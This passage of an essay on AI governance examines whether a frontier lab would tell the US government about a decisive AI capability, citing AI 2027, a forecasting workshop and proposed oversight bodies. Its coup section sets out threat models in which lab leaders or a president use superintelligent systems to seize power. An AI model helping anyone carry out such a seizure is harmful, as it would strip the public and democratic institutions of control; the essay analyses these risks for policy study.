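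Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race, but he came to believe that rivals would race almost as hard as they could anyway and that China would learn the main facts through espionage. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He wants labs to publish their best internal test results once their models pass an agreed score, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers test every model still in internal use. A lab that had publicly promised to do this would break its promise if it told only the president.

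### Coups and the reasons to hide

Some leaders might stay silent because they want the power for themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and uses this to argue for putting the state in charge. Kokotajlo describes how a leader could seize control without having planned a coup. Executives who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power and ask their AI systems how to avoid one, and their efforts to protect themselves could gradually lead to a takeover.

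A lab leader who intended to overthrow the president would have reason not to brief him. Kokotajlo's prediction therefore holds only for leaders who are willing to share power with the president, or who need his help more than they fear him.

The president could also abuse the technology. One reader replied to Kokotajlo that developers who gave the president an honest account would only shift the power to him. He could nationalize the lab, or pressure its staff while everyone pretended that the normal democratic process still applied. A lab leader who believed this might hide a decisive capability to prevent a coup, and would behave just like a leader hiding it to prepare one.

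The lab's choice of whom to tell in government may reveal more about its motives than its decision to tell anyone at all. If the lab's leader informs congressional leaders from both parties as well as the White House, it is harder for either the company or the president to use the system alone. Telling more people also raises the risk of a leak.

A partnership between the lab and the state can leave everyone else without a say. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. The committee then has power over the fate of humanity.

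### Exercises and a forecasting workshop

In a tabletop exercise, people play the lab, the president, China and other parties, and respond to events. In principle, this is a good way to study disclosure, because the lab's player has to decide what to say before knowing how the others will react.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people for *AI 2027*, which they wrote as a single story, one period at a time, then scrapped and began again. The number of exercises doesn't show how often a lab chose to brief the White House. Estimating that would require a tally of what the players did in each game and who they were, because a former official may play a chief executive as far more cooperative than a real one would be. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills for AI emergencies, and an agency that ran them could include a lab that has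 to decide whether to call the government.

The numerical evidence on who would be in control is better. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, published around May 2025, reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the CIA, the Pentagon and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. The participants considered an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. They were asked to assume that it is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate "the probability that this system is built and acquired via a USG-led project".

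A project counted as led by the US government (USG) only if officials decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. The average answer was 34 per cent, 28 among the forecasters and 40 among the experts. The participants divided it among five forms:

| Form of government-led project | Probability | How much choice a lab would have |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs in one consortium | 14% | It varies, since the category includes both willing and nationalized labs |
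| One private contractor | 9% | The lab signs willingly, though perhaps under pressure |
| One government lab from start to finish | 4% | None, unless the lab had joined the state before the project began |
| A project that moves from a private lab to a government lab | 4% | Usually little, although a willing transfer would also count |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | None |

About two thirds of the 34 per cent went to the first two forms, in which labs might agree to take part. But companies counted as contractors even if they signed under pressure from officials, as long as nobody used legal force. By this standard, Anthropic would have been a willing contractor if it had given in to the Pentagon in February 2026. The transfer of an unfinished project from one private lab to the state, the closest match to a handover, received only 4 per cent, even with forced transfers included.

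The other 66 per cent includes outcomes in which labs involve the government. The definition excluded a case in which the White House receives daily reports on a training run and could stop it, if the company then deploys the model itself. A lab could therefore inform officials, let them test the model and accept a veto without being part of a government-led project. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it, which would not count either.

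The estimates are very uncertain, with an average 90 per cent range of 11 to 61 per cent for the main question, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The organizers also compiled 35 past American innovations, and a model that weighted five groups of them equally gave 59 per cent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate that a "government project" would develop transformative AI stood at 13 per cent at the time. The questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that the answer depends heavily on whether AI turns out to be more like a fighter jet or more like earlier AI models.

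### Five courses on the eve of a decisive capability

A lab may stay silent without ever formally deciding to conceal anything. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the company uses its new system internally because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Officials have heard of an intelligence explosion but have other priorities, so they don't ask the company about it. Silence is most likely if a small team can finish the work within months, the lab doesn't need the model to earn money, and its leaders distrust the administration. Silence would be much harder if Kokotajlo were wrong about training methods and AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

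A lab's leaders are more likely to brief a few officials privately when they expect a leak and already know someone they trust in the White House. Their warning could arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a government system set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time a critical warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests a similar channel for a government-run AGI project, but a private lab would need an official who recognised the warning's importance to send it on the lab's behalf.

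A lab will probably ask the government for protection when it is more worried about theft than embarrassment. National security professionals interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* said China could copy a lab's work, then secretly sabotage what the lab did next, letting Chinese companies finish first. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists resources that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments. But a lab that asks for them has to reveal how weak its defences are. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, said that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, many would want to "shut this all down", by which he meant moving the most sensitive research out of such companies.

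In a conditional offer of shared control, the lab gives officials a say over training or release in return for something such as limits on its rivals, legal protection or more computing power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting the country's computing resources under one organization would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Participants in the forecasting workshop said that a lab that cares about safety might also join to influence the speed and precautions of the work, and that any lab might join to avoid harsher measures later. Such an offer requires a partner who will keep the bargain. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. A cautious lab that would refuse the personal control of one president might accept such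 a board, but Congress would have to create it before the lab needed it.

A lab would hand over its system only under unusual conditions. Its leaders might find that they could not control or protect it, or become convinced that the state would seize it anyway. They would also have to see the government as more legitimate than themselves. Four workshop participants noted that government labs were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent, so the state would need the lab's researchers as well as the model weights. Some of those researchers might resign.

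An outsider would see only indirect signs of any of these courses, and each sign has a more ordinary explanation.

| Course | What an outsider might see | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The lab's spending on computing keeps rising while its products stop improving, and its researchers publish less | The next model has technical problems |
| Private briefing | The chief executive visits the White House at short notice, and officials suddenly speak differently about AI | Talks about a contract or a bill |
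| Request for protection | Government security staff appear at data centres, and foreign employees lose access to some projects | New terms in an existing defence contract |
| Conditional shared control | The lab backs a specific bill or antitrust exemption, and rivals complain of favouritism | Routine lobbying |
| Handover | Researchers move to a secure site, releases stop, and Congress approves a large secret budget | The government has compelled the lab |

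Silence and a private briefing are the hardest to tell apart, because the public learns nothing in either case. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council five months before it announces, in July, that it has achieved AGI. Until the announcement, a journalist or a member of Congress outside the small informed group could not have known whether the company had told the president or no one.
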